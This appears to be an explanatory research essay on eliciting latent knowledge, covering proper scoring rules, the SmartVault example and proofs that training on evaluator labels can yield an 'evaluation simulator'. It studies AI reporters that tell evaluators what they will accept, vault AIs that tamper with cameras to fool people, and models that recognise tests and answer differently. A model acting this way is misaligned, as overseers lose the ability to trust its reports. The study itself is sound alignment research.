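# Does truthful reporting learned on checkable questions carry over to uncheckable ones?

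## What does a proper scoring rule reward, and where does the reward stop?

Developers train AI systems in large part by scoring their answers, which requires something to compare each answer with. For a weather forecast that is the next day's weather, and for a sum it is the correct total. A capable system may also have information that its developers lack and cannot check, for instance that a security camera no longer shows the room it points at. The problem of getting a system to report such information is usually called eliciting latent knowledge, after the paper of that name by Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021). The simplest training strategy they consider uses only questions that people can answer with confidence, in the hope that the system will also answer honestly where people cannot. How sound that hope is depends first on what a score can reward, which statisticians and weather forecasters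 have studied since the 1950s in their work on proper scoring rules.

The *evaluator* is the person or system whose judgement supplies the training labels or rewards. The *reporter* is the model, or the part of a model, that answers questions about what the AI knows. Christiano and colleagues picture it as a second output attached to a network that already predicts what the cameras will show. A question is *resolvable* if whoever scores the reports will learn its true answer in time to use it in training. It is *unresolvable* if it has a true answer that the scorer will never learn or will learn too late.

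### Proper and strictly proper rules

A *scoring rule* takes a stated probability and the actual outcome, and returns a number. Some authors treat the number as a reward, but Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, treat it as a penalty, so lower is better. A forecaster can use her belief about an event's probability to calculate the expected penalty for each report she might make. The rule is *proper* if, whatever she believes, no report has a lower expected penalty than reporting her belief, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a higher one.

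Waghmare and Ziegel credit Brier with the first attempt, in 1950, at a scoring rule that forecasters could not game by reporting dishonestly, and John McCarthy with the first clear statement, in 1956, of the general condition such a rule must meet. Under the *Brier rule*, the penalty is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Under the *logarithmic rule*, from a 1952 paper by Good, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

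Suppose that a forecaster gives a probability of 0.7 to the answer "yes" and reports r. With probability 0.7 her Brier penalty will be (1 − r)², and with probability 0.3 it will be r². The expected penalty is therefore

0.7(1 − r)² + 0.3r² = r² − 1.4r + 0.7 = (r − 0.7)² + 0.21.

The squared term is zero only at r = 0.7. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the general form of the expected penalty, which for a belief q is (r − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term, here 0.21, comes from uncertainty, and no choice of report can lower it. The expected penalty is 0.21 for an honest report of 0.7 and 0.25 for an exaggerated 0.9, so the whole incentive against that exaggeration is 0.04. A smaller exaggeration, to 0.75, adds only 0.0025.

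For the logarithmic rule the proof in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) sets the derivative of the expected score to zero, which again happens only at the true belief. The two rules differ in how they treat certainty, since a fully confident wrong answer has an infinite logarithmic penalty and a Brier penalty of just 1. Not every plausible rule is strictly proper, or even proper, as the expected penalties for a belief of 0.7 make plain:

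| Rule | Report 0.6 | Report 0.7 | Report 0.9 | Report 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Logarithmic | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.76 | infinite |
| Zero-one loss | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Absolute error | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

Absolute error, the distance between report and outcome, is improper because a forecaster who is 70 per cent sure minimises expected loss by claiming certainty. Zero-one loss is 1 if the report falls on the wrong side of one half and 0 otherwise. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) uses it as a prominent example of a rule that is proper but not strictly proper. Truthful reporting minimises expected loss under this rule, but a forecaster who is 70 per cent sure does equally well by reporting 0.9.

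A forecaster minimizes the expected penalty by reporting what they believe, which may be mistaken. An answer is *truthful* if it is true, and *honest* if the speaker believes it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines the two separately and gives the example of a weather station whose wind gauge has jammed at "no wind". A reporter that has not learned of the fault and answers "no wind" during a gale is honest but wrong. Honesty is the best policy under a proper rule because the penalty depends on the outcome, and the forecaster has nothing better than their belief to predict it with. Without an outcome, the rule has no other way to elicit the belief.

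### Questions that resolve only some of the time

Now let the question resolve with probability p, and let p depend neither on the report nor on the answer. If the question does not resolve, the forecaster pays nothing. The expected penalty for a belief of 0.7 becomes

p × [(r − 0.7)² + 0.21].

Multiplying a scoring rule by a positive constant does not change which report is best, so 0.7 is still the best report whether p is 0.5 or 0.001. At p = 0 the expression is zero for every r, so the forecaster has no reason to prefer an honest report to a dishonest one.

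This is why random audits work. Suppose an auditor collects reports on a hundred questions, then picks one at random and finds out the answer. The forecaster cannot know in advance which question the auditor will pick, so an honest report minimizes the expected penalty on each of the hundred, even though only one is checked. The incentive covers only questions that the auditor might pick and can find the answer to. Adding unanswerable questions to the pool does not create an incentive to report honestly on them, because p, the probability that a true answer arrives, stays at zero for those questions however often the auditor picks them.

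The general theorems have the same limit. Waghmare and Ziegel show that a forecaster who faces many different cases and minimises the expected penalty must give the right forecast in all of them except a set with probability zero. Boeken and colleagues call a forecast "observationally correct" if it is right under every condition that has a positive chance of occurring, and "counterfactually correct" if it is right under the conditions that have no chance of occurring. A strictly proper score guarantees only observational correctness, because any two forecasts that agree on the conditions that can occur earn the same expected score, however much they disagree elsewhere.

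So p can be very small without spoiling the incentive, at least for a forecaster who already has her belief. If forming the belief takes work, p may need to be larger. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, consider students who grade one another's essays. A teaching assistant re-marks a random selection. Students are rewarded on those essays according to how well they agree with the assistant, and they receive a fixed amount for the rest. Careful and truthful grading is then each student's best strategy whatever the others do, provided the chance that an essay is re-marked exceeds a minimum. That minimum is the reward needed to make up for the effort of careful grading, divided by the extra reward the effort brings when the essay is re-marked.

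Suppose a grader scored with the Brier rule would report 0.5 without reading an essay and either 0.7 or 0.3 after reading it. Reading lowers her expected penalty in an audit from 0.25 to 0.21. If the effort of reading is as bad for her as a penalty of 0.01, reading is worthwhile only if the audit probability is at least 0.01/0.04, or one in four. A designer can make up for rarer audits by raising the stakes, since multiplying the penalty by ten offsets auditing a tenth as often. This doesn't work if there are no audits, because the expected penalty is then zero whatever the stakes.

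### Selective resolution

The assumption that p does not depend on the answer carries a good deal of weight, and in the cases of most interest it is likely to be false. Consider the question whether somebody has tampered with a camera. Let tampering occur in 30 of every 100 cases. Investigators notice half of it, and the 15 cases they miss never receive a label. They confirm all 70 clean cases as clean. The scored cases then comprise 15 with tampering and 70 without, and a reporter that cannot tell the cases apart has the expected penalty

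0.15(1 − r)² + 0.70r²,

which is lowest at r = 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18. The honest report of 0.3 costs 0.137 and the understated one costs 0.124. Every label in this example is correct and the rule is strictly proper, and yet the best report is too low by about two fifths.

Multiplying any proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome makes it improper. The best report is then the true probability times the weight, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. (In the camera example, the weights are one half for tampering and one for no tampering.) *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) takes this result from earlier work by Gneiting and Ranjan, and shows in a simulation how badly selecting observations by outcome can mislead. One forecaster knows the mean of the distribution that produces each observation, and another deliberately adds 2.5 to that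 mean. Over all observations, the biased forecaster has a mean squared error of 6.96, against 0.67 for the well-informed one. Over the largest 5 per cent of observations, the biased forecaster has the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12.

If investigators knew that they caught exactly half of all tampering, they could count each detected case twice, which would restore the best report to 0.3. But they cannot work out the detection rate from the detected cases alone. As the detection rate approaches zero, so does the best report, no matter how common tampering is.

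The effect of selection also depends on what the reporter can observe. Suppose it can distinguish clumsy tampering from skilful tampering, and the investigators only ever catch the clumsy kind. Skilful tampering is then a case with p = 0, so the score doesn't constrain the reporter's answer there. When the reporter can't tell the cases apart, selection instead pulls its answer in a definite wrong direction.

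A forecaster's report may also influence which forecasts can be checked. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example in which a decision maker picks whichever of two options is forecast as more likely to succeed. The true chances are 0.5 and 0.25. An honest forecaster sees the decision maker pick the better option and expects a Brier penalty of 0.25. A forecaster who reports 0.2 for the better option and a correct 0.25 for the worse one steers the decision to the worse option, whose outcome is easier to predict, and expects a penalty of about 0.19. Nobody tries the better option, so the false forecast about it is never scored.

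### Kinds of unresolved question

Questions lack a usable outcome for different reasons, and the reason makes a difference to what a score can do.

Some questions resolve too late for their scores to be used in training. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to forecast events under a proper score, using events that have already resolved. Live questions of the same sort can stay open for weeks or months, and questions about economic and political outcomes decades away are the extreme case. A human forecaster may be honest today because she expects a payment in 2050. Training has no equivalent of that expectation, because an answer can affect the model's parameters only if its score arrives before training ends.

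Other questions do receive an answer, but it is a judge's opinion. In 2006 the betting exchange TradeSports let users bet on whether North Korea would fire a ballistic missile that landed outside its airspace before the end of July. North Korea did so on July 5, as media around the world reported. But the contract required confirmation by the US Department of Defense, and according to *Augur* (2015), the department had not given it. A trader who was sure of the launch but doubted the confirmation did best to forecast whether the launch would be confirmed. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, make a similar point about markets on claims with no fixed criterion of resolution, where betting often amounts to predicting whether somebody will prove the claim. In such cases p may well be 1 and the rule strictly proper, but the rule elicits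 an honest forecast of the verdict, which matches an honest answer to the original question only as far as the judge is reliable.

Some questions never resolve. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a way to pay forecasters without any outcome, and mentions the causal effects of policies among the things that are hard to verify. We can observe a country that adopted a policy, but not the same country at the same time without it, and neither waiting nor spending more money would change that. A developer who still needs a label can ask a person for an opinion, but the question then becomes one that a judge settles, with the same incentive as other questions of that kind.

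Better instruments can let a scorer resolve questions that were previously unresolvable. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, whose existence and position astronomers inferred from irregularities in Uranus's orbit before Johann Galle observed the planet through a telescope in 1846. Even so, instruments are unlikely ever to cover every fact of interest.

### From the best report to the trained reporter

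An incentive applies to a forecaster who already has a belief and chooses what to report. Training starts without such a forecaster and adjusts the parameters of a single function until its average penalty on the scored questions is low. For example, *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) added a Brier term to a language model's reward, using questions with known answers. The trained function also answers questions that nobody scored.

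A neural network uses the same parameters to answer scored and unscored questions, so training on the scored questions also changes its answers to the unscored ones. In a lookup table with a separate entry for every question, training would move the scored entries towards the right values and leave the rest unchanged. The score does not measure whether the changes to a network's unscored answers are improvements.

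Friedl and colleagues illustrate this with a reporter that answers questions about the weather. Its developers can reward correct answers about temperature, rainfall and wind speed, which they have measured, but they have no measurement of sunshine. The reporter may be able to infer the sunshine from the other readings, but the reward cannot depend directly on whether it reports what it inferred. Many functions answer every question about temperature, rainfall and wind correctly and disagree about sunshine. Which one training produces depends on the *inductive bias*, which is whatever makes training settle on one of several solutions that fit the training data equally well. The network's design, its starting parameters and the procedure that adjusts them all contribute to this bias.

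When p = 0, a human forecaster's payment doesn't depend on what she reports. This may be only a mild problem, because even a slight preference for honesty, or the effort of inventing a lie, would be enough to make her report truthfully. We can't assume a trained reporter has such a preference. Any tendency to keep stating what the AI believes has to come from the inductive bias of training. Christiano and colleagues describe an honest reporter and a dishonest one with identical training loss, and write that it is not obvious which one training would find.

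## How can two different reporters earn the same score?

The dishonest reporter in that pair answers by predicting what its evaluator would accept as true. The idea slightly predates the 2021 report. Christiano (2020), in *Inaccessible Information*, imagined a model that predicts very well what a woman named Alice will say next. The model may represent her thoughts in detail, because they explain what she says, but have no direct way to answer "What is Alice thinking?" Its developers can check its predictions against what she says, but they have nothing to check a description of her thoughts against.

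A year later, in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano described two policies, or rules for choosing answers, that training might produce. In his example, a developer trains an AI to make money and to answer questions, but trains the answers only on questions that people can answer reliably. Under the *intended policy*, the AI translates what it believes into ordinary language. If it bought a stock because it expects a merger, it says so when asked. Under the *instrumental policy*, a term from the 2020 essay, the AI gives whatever answer will earn a low loss. When the loss measures disagreement with human answers, this means predicting how a human would answer.

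An honest reporter follows the intended policy. The 2021 report calls this reporter the "direct translator" and the dishonest one the "human simulator". Friedl and colleagues call the dishonest one an *evaluation simulator*, since the evaluator need not be a person.

### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which protects a diamond from thieves. It has many sensors, and devices that can act on the room in complicated combinations. Its owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the devices well enough to stop a clever robber, so an AI operates them.

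The core of this AI is a *predictor*, which takes what the camera has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge how good the predicted videos look, a second model learns to imitate their judgements, and a search picks the actions whose predicted video that model rates highest. The people do not need to understand the actions, and often could not. But the diamond also looks safe on video if the actions put a convincing fake on the pedestal or feed the camera a false picture.

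The predictor must somehow account for the tampering, or it could not have predicted what the camera would show. So the developers add a reporter that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train the reporter on scenes in which a weak AI operates the vault. That AI also tampers with the sensors sometimes, but so clumsily that anyone watching can tell.

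### How each reporter finds its answer

To compare the reporters exactly, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor makes its predictions with a Bayes net. This is a network of variables, called nodes, in which each node's probability distribution depends on the nodes with arrows pointing to it. The predictor fixes the nodes for the first part of the video and for the actions, computes the joint distribution of all the other nodes, and reads the second part of the video from it. If the diamond will appear on camera because of a robber's tampering, that joint distribution represents the tampering.

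The human evaluator has her own Bayes net, with different nodes. She sees both parts of the video and the actions, infers what probably happened, and answers using the nodes the question is about.

The honest reporter translates the predictor's conclusions into the human's nodes. The predictor might have a node for every point in space, recording what is there, while the human has a single node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". The honest reporter searches the points until it finds the diamond, sets the human's node to match, and answers from that node.

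The simulator takes much less from the predictor. It copies the first part of the video, the actions and the predicted second part, then carries out the human's inference from those. Both reporters then read an answer off the human's nodes, which the honest reporter has filled with what the human should believe and the simulator with what she would believe after watching the video.

In *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, Christiano writes an idealised human's answer to a question q, after observations ω, as

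HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω)).

Here s is a possible course of events in the human's model of the world, and O(s) is what she would observe if it happened. She works out how probable each course of events is, given what she observed, and "Answer" turns those probabilities into words. An ideal simulator computes exactly this. The formula depends on the case only through ω, so two cases with the same footage and actions get the same answer, whatever happened to the diamond. An honest reporter can apply the same "Answer" function to the predictor's translated beliefs, which may include events that left no trace a human would recognise.

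The Alignment Research Center, which published the 2021 report, gives an example in its *ELK prize results* where the two reporters' answers suddenly diverge. A robber takes the diamond after covering the camera with a screen that shows a film of the room with the diamond in it. The screen takes one second to go up on the first attempt, half a second on the second, a quarter on the third, and so on, until on the tenth it goes up between two camera frames. An honest reporter gives much the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts. A simulator reports that the diamond is missing on the first nine attempts and safe on the tenth.

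The reporters can also give different probabilities. In another of Christiano and colleagues' examples, some of the vault's action sequences repeatedly access one location in memory, which can corrupt nearby memory and eventually the camera feed. The predictor has learned this, and gives a 49 per cent chance of tampering and a 1 per cent chance that the vault really stops the robber. The human notices the memory accesses but doesn't think they matter, and puts both chances at 1 per cent. The diamond looks safe in about half of the predicted videos, and in those the human considers tampering and a real success equally likely. A simulator therefore gives the diamond a 25 per cent chance of being safe, while an honest reporter gives it 1 per cent.

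### A tie in training and a gap afterwards

Suppose the developers collect 1,000 training cases in which the evaluator is always right about whether the diamond is safe, and the predictor's beliefs are correct too. The honest reporter matches every label because the labels are true, and the simulator also matches them all because the evaluator produced them. Both score 1,000 out of 1,000, and no other way of scoring these answers could distinguish the two reporters, because they give the same answers.

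Then the vault starts to use more sophisticated plans. Of the next 100 cases, 20 involve tampering that the evaluator would miss. The honest reporter gets all 100 right and the simulator gets 80. If the evaluator also marks these later cases, however, the ranking is reversed:

| Cases and marking | Honest reporter | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 training cases, every label correct | 1,000 | 1,000 |
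| 100 later cases, marked against the truth | 100 | 80 |
| 100 later cases, marked by the evaluator | 80 | 100 |
| 1,000 training cases, 10 predictably mislabelled | 990 | 1,000 |

Developers who test their reporter with the same evaluator who trained it would therefore conclude that the simulator generalises perfectly and that the honest reporter is wrong 20 per cent of the time.

An obvious response is to find a better evaluator. Christiano and colleagues consider having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the cases herself. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 90 and 17 and concludes that nothing is wrong. The operator correctly labels a case that the observer would have mislabeled, so a reporter that simulates the observer now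 scores lower than the honest one.

But a reporter that reasons as thoroughly as it can within the human's model checks all hundred weaknesses, finds number 9 and matches the operator's labels. It fails only when the vault exploits something outside human understanding, such as an unfamiliar fact about transistors, and no operator will have deliberately produced training cases of that kind. Christiano and colleagues expect the same of evaluators who have AI assistants. In the earlier example, a better evaluator who caught 15 of the 20 hidden cases would raise her simulator's later score from 80 to 95, a worthwhile gain. The simulator would still tie with the honest reporter in training, and it would still get wrong the five cases that the better evaluator could not detect.

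### Predictable mistakes

So far every training label has been correct. Suppose the evaluator instead mislabels 10 of the 1,000 training cases, always because glare on the lens hides the pedestal. The honest reporter gives the true answer in those cases and scores 990. The simulator has learned to predict the evaluator's mistakes under glare, so it scores 1,000, as the last row of the table shows. Training that minimizes the loss would now select the simulator. Friedl and colleagues have proved a theorem based on this observation.

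If the mistakes followed no pattern, neither reporter could anticipate them and both would score about 990. Whether the AI can find a pattern depends partly on how much it knows. In *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, Yudkowsky (2016) imagines teaching an AI what a strawberry is by having a person press a button whenever she sees one on a pedestal. One day she slips on a banana peel and presses the button for a scarf. This is noise to a system that knows only about fruit, but a system that also models the control room can learn that the button is more likely to be pressed when there is a banana peel on the floor. The strawberry affects the label only through the person's eyes, judgement and finger, so a model of those steps can account for mistakes that a model of strawberries cannot.

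A proper score can separate the two reporters even when the evaluator's errors are only partly predictable. Suppose there are 40 cases with glare and the evaluator gets 10 of them wrong, but neither reporter can tell which 10. If the reporters only answer yes or no, both do best by giving the true answer every time, so they tie at 990. If they state probabilities under the Brier rule, an honest reporter that is certain of the truth gets a penalty of 1 for each wrong label, for a total of 10. The simulator gives the true answer a probability of 0.75 in all 40 cases, and its total penalty is lower, at 40 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 7.5.

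An inductive bias towards honesty could outweigh a few such errors. In *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly*, Christiano argues that it cannot do so indefinitely, because the bias is a fixed advantage and the errors add up. If developers keep collecting data and sometimes make mistakes, without correcting them or making training ignore them, training eventually produces the instrumental policy however good the bias is. If one case in a hundred contains an error, a bias strong enough to offset 50 predictable errors would no longer be enough after 5,000 cases. The appendix on data errors in the 2021 report sets a stricter standard and aims for practically no errors. If 10,000 examples are enough to train the honest reporter, any error rate well below one in 10,000 is acceptable. If training takes a billion examples, the rate would have to be about one in a billion.

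Christiano and colleagues nevertheless think that bad data is the more tractable part of the problem, and the appendix proposes several remedies. One is to stop rewarding exact imitation. A commenter on *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* pointed out that even the wording of a correct answer depends on the person giving it. A reporter that models the person therefore gains an advantage even on questions she answers correctly. The proposed loss compares each answer with an alternative and penalises it only if a human confidently judges it the worse of the two. The developers could also train an AI critic to point out how a human's judgement might be mistaken, and drop the cases in which she is no longer sure. Or they could look for the few training examples that most influence how the reporter answers in confusing situations, then relabel them more carefully or discard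 them.

These remedies help with errors that someone can be led to notice or doubt. The critic, for instance, has to make its objection clear to the same evaluator who made the mistake. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between errors that a model may not learn, because a simple rule fits the rest of the data, and systematic errors that it is rewarded for fitting. Even removing all 10 mislabelled cases would only restore the tie, with both reporters scoring 990 out of 990. Christiano and colleagues concentrate on the inductive bias mainly for this reason. Yudkowsky puts more weight on the labels, since for a sufficiently intelligent system the best classifier of the training cases will always include the person who pressed the button. The two positions are compatible, because an honest reporter needs both labels that don't lower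 its score for honest answers and a bias that favours it when the scores are equal.

### When the outcome is a verdict

A proper scoring rule does not remove the advantage that predictable mistakes give the simulator, because here it elicits a forecast of the evaluator's verdict. In the earlier example, tampering occurred in 30 of 100 cases, and investigators left the 15 they missed unlabelled. Suppose that they now label those 15 "safe". A reporter that cannot tell the cases apart, and gives each the same probability r of tampering, has the expected Brier penalty

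0.15(1 − r)² + 0.85r² = (r − 0.15)² + 0.1275.

The best-scoring report is 0.15, half the true rate. It was about 0.18 when the missed cases were unlabelled, so the false labels distort the report more than the missing ones did. The honest report of 0.3 receives a penalty of 0.15, which is 0.0225 more than the penalty for the best-scoring report.

The honest reporter's extra penalty grows with the AI's knowledge. Suppose the AI can recognise tampering with certainty and can also tell which tampering the investigators will notice. An honest reporter gives all 30 tampering cases a probability of 1 and receives the full penalty on the 15 that the investigators miss, which again averages 0.15 over the hundred cases. A simulator predicts every label correctly and receives no penalty. Its advantage rises from 0.0225 to 0.15, even though the investigators are no worse at their job than before.

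A developer who knows how often the verdicts are wrong can correct the score. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) defines scores that use a biased stand-in for the outcome and yet rank reports, on average, as a strictly proper rule would with the true outcome. The correction uses two error rates, which *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) writes as e₀, the chance of a positive label when the event did not happen, and e₁, the chance of a negative label when it did. For the investigators e₀ is 0 and e₁ is 0.5. The corrected penalty is then r² for a case labelled "safe" and 2(1 − r)² − r² for a case labelled "tampering". Over the hundred cases it averages

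0.15[2(1 − r)² − r²] + 0.85r² = 0.3(1 − r)² + 0.7r²,

which is lowest at the honest 0.3.

As with the detection rate earlier, however, the labels alone do not reveal e₁. *Replication Markets* (2020), which applies these scores to forecasts of whether scientific findings will replicate, identifies the remaining challenge as finding a stand-in with known error rates. The correction also assumes that the error rates are the same across all the kinds of case a reporter can tell apart. If the investigators catch all clumsy tampering and no skilful tampering, e₁ is still 0.5 overall, but it is 1 for the skilful kind. A reporter that can recognise skilful tampering sees it labelled "safe" every time, so its penalty is r² and its best report is zero. The method requires that e₀ and e₁ do not add up to 1, and in these cases they do. No other correction would help, because the label is "safe" whether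 or not anyone has tampered and so contains no information about tampering.

### No plan to deceive

A simulator may report that a diamond is safe when the predictor's computation implies that it is gone. This is dishonest in the sense used here, but it doesn't require a plan to deceive anyone. Researchers use the term *deceptive alignment* for a system that has its own aims and behaves as its developers want during training because that will help it achieve those aims later. Christiano calls the instrumental policy closely related, but thinks that the concept of an instrumental policy makes sense without any definition of alignment or of a system that optimises. He often has in mind models that game the loss for its own sake, without also aiming to gain influence. The simulator in the Bayes-net example doesn't even need the aim of gaming the loss. It applies one procedure to every question,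 and that procedure doesn't take into account the effects of its answers.

The difference matters for testing. Suppose the developers secretly replace the diamond with a good fake and ask the reporter where the diamond is. A reporter that simulates an evaluator who doesn't know about the switch will answer that it is on the pedestal, so the test will expose it. A system that answers strategically might recognise the test and tell the truth. Christiano and colleagues treat models that carry out their own optimisation as a separate and possibly harder case, partly because such a model may be able to tell that a question could not have come from the training set and answer it differently.

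A simulator can do serious harm without any such strategy. The SmartVault's search keeps actions that get good answers from the reporter. If the reporter is a simulator, actions that fool the human get the same good answers as actions that protect the diamond. When fooling her is easier, the search will tend to select tampering, even though neither the search nor the reporter has the goal of deceiving her.

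## What has been proved about training on correct answers?

So far, the tie between the honest reporter and the evaluation simulator rests on examples such as the SmartVault. In June 2026, Friedl and colleagues proved general results about when rewarding true answers also rewards honest ones, when training is certain to produce a simulator, and when it may produce one even though every label was correct.

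### The weather reporter as a diagram

Their proofs use *causal influence diagrams*, which are Bayes nets whose arrows run from causes to effects, with extra nodes for an agent's decision and its reward. In a diagram of the weather reporter, the temperature, rainfall, wind speed, sunshine and the question asked are all *chance nodes*, which the reporter does not control. The reporter's answer is a *decision node*, D, with arrows from whatever the reporter observes before it answers. The reward is a *utility node*, U, with arrows from everything the reward depends on. The diagram gives probabilities for the chance nodes but not for the decision. A *policy* gives the probability of each answer after each possible observation.

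A variable is *observable* if the developers can measure it and *latent* if they cannot. Sunshine is latent here, but the reward can still depend on it indirectly because sunshine affects the temperature.

Developers can also vary the conditions of training. An *intervention* replaces the rule that sets a variable, for example by jamming the wind gauge at "no wind", which produces a new distribution over all the variables. Friedl and colleagues therefore define an *agent* as something that supplies a policy for every distribution, including those absent from training. An agent is *robustly capable* on a set of distributions if the policy it supplies for each one earns the highest possible expected reward there.

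A *training strategy* has three parts: an objective, a sampling procedure and an algorithm. The objective is a reward that depends only on observable variables. The sampling procedure picks interventions from those available to the developers, tries out policies, and records the observable variables and rewards. The algorithm takes a starting agent and this record, and returns a trained agent. A strategy would solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge if the trained agent were robustly capable and answered honestly, even about sunshine.

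### When honest answers are true

Friedl and colleagues use two versions of the diagram, one for the world as it is and one for what the agent believes about it. An answer is truthful if it matches the first, and honest if it is the most probable value in the second, given what the agent observes. An agent that gives sunshine a probability of 0.6, rain 0.2 and fog 0.2 answers honestly if it says "sunshine". The agent itself counts as honest only if it never gives a dishonest answer under any distribution.

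An honest answer can be false because the person giving it lacks information or has a poor model. Friedl and colleagues illustrate the first case with a football referee who rightly trusts linesmen with 99 per cent accuracy, and who makes a wrong offside call when they are mistaken. In the second case, the linesmen are perfect, but the referee believes they have taken bribes and ignores a correct report.

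Theorem 4.1 gives conditions that exclude both kinds of error. If the agent's observations determine the answer, then above some level of capability its best guess is always true, and the honest policies are exactly the truthful ones. Friedl and colleagues call a variable *guessable* if every possible observation makes one value the most likely and that value has no chance of being wrong. They prove that this is the same as certainty, so observations from linesmen who are 99 per cent accurate do not meet the theorem's requirement.

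The requirement on capability comes from an earlier theorem by two of the same authors. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) studies an agent that faces a wide range of changes to its environment and knows which change has occurred. The changes are *local interventions* and random mixtures of them. A local intervention alters a variable by a fixed rule, for example by making a gauge stick or a thermometer read three degrees too high. If the agent follows the best possible policy under every such change, an outsider can work out the causes and probabilities in its environment from its policies alone. The theorem covers almost all environments in which the best policy depends on the conditions, except in finely balanced cases.

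To illustrate the method, suppose a reporter is rewarded for correctly saying whether it is sunny, without observing anything. Someone makes the sun shine with probability q and otherwise leaves the weather alone, and the reporter knows q. If its answer switches from "no" to "yes" at q = 0.375, it must put the natural chance of sunshine at 0.2, because that makes the total chance of sunshine 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5, the point where both answers are equally likely to be correct.

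A real agent will fall short of the best policy. Richens and Everitt call the expected reward it loses its *regret*, and show that for small regret the errors in the reconstructed probabilities grow only in proportion to it. Friedl and colleagues use the diagram to extend this bound to the agent's belief about the answer. When the observation makes the true answer certain, the agent gives that answer a probability of at least 1 minus some multiple of the regret. If that multiple is below one half, no other answer can be more probable.

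The multiple can be large if the observation is rare. Suppose a warning sign appears in one case in 1,000 and always means somebody has tampered with the camera. The true probability of seeing the sign with tampering is 0.001, and the true probability of seeing it without tampering is zero. An agent that estimates these at 0.0004 and 0.0006 is wrong by only 0.0006 on each, but when it sees the sign, it concludes that the camera is sound. If the sign appeared in half of all cases, the same wrong conclusion would require errors of more than 0.25. An agent may therefore need to be far more capable to recognise rare tampering than to report ordinary weather correctly.

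Richens and Everitt's exact result is also limited to variables that influence the reward. It covers sunshine if sunshine affects the temperature and the reward depends on the temperature, but it doesn't cover a rainbow that the reporter cannot see and that changes none of the measurements. A reporter could earn the full reward without any accurate belief about such a rainbow, and it would then have no latent knowledge of the rainbow to elicit.

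The incentive to be honest requires much less than this. If an infallible video review checks every call and the referee is rewarded for correct ones, even the suspicious referee does best by calling what he thinks is most likely.

### Two goals with the same training reward

Friedl and colleagues treat dishonest answers outside training as a case of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system keeps its skills in new conditions but applies them to a different goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. Going there had earned the same reward in training as collecting the coin.

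A training environment is *ambiguous* between two goals if the same policies are best for both under every training distribution. An unintended goal *diverges substantially* from the intended one if, under some other distribution, every policy that is best for the unintended goal is very poor for the intended one. Lemma 1 concerns a training strategy that may output any agent robustly capable on the training distributions. If the environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and a substantially divergent one, the strategy may output an agent that pursues the divergent goal in new conditions.

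To prove this, Friedl and colleagues take an agent whose policies are best for the divergent goal everywhere. Because of the ambiguity, its policies in training are also best for the intended goal, so the strategy may output this agent. Under the distribution where the goals diverge, the agent performs very badly on the intended goal.

The same argument applies to any divergent goal, such as getting the measured variables right but always answering "no sunshine". The lemma gives no reason to expect a simulator over a reporter with that goal, or to expect either over an honest reporter.

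### An engineer who checks code

Friedl and colleagues apply the lemma to reporting by adding a node E for the evaluator's verdict. In their example, an AI predicts whether pieces of code are correct, and a human engineer judges the same code. The AI earns 1 if its answer matches her verdict and 0 otherwise.

Suppose first that the engineer makes *learnable mistakes* during training, meaning that, given what the AI observes, the best guess about her verdict sometimes differs from the best guess about the truth. For example, she might miss a certain timing bug in 60 per cent of the snippets that contain it, while the AI always recognises the bug but cannot tell when she will miss it. For a snippet with the bug, answering "correct" scores 0.6 on average and answering "incorrect" scores 0.4, so the best policy is to call the faulty code correct. By Theorem 5.1, every robustly capable agent is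 then dishonest and an evaluation simulator.

If she overlooked the bug only 40 per cent of the time, the honest answer would score higher, and her mistakes would not count as learnable. The threshold is one half because the AI answers only yes or no. When the reporters stated probabilities under the Brier rule, the simulator gained an advantage from glare that misled the evaluator only one time in four.

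The theorem requires more than perfect performance in training. An AI could have the same blind spot as the engineer and believe the faulty code is correct whenever she is likely to approve it. It would earn the highest possible reward and be honest, though wrong. The proof rules out such an AI with the earlier result that sufficiently capable agents know the truth. That result applies only to agents that do well under every local intervention, including those the developers never used.

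Dishonesty in this sense also covers a wide range of behaviour. An AI that copies the engineer's mistakes about timing bugs in training could still tell the truth about them in new conditions. The theorem also doesn't cover models that earn less than the maximum training reward. These include the students that Harris and colleagues describe, which copy only part of a weaker teacher's errors.

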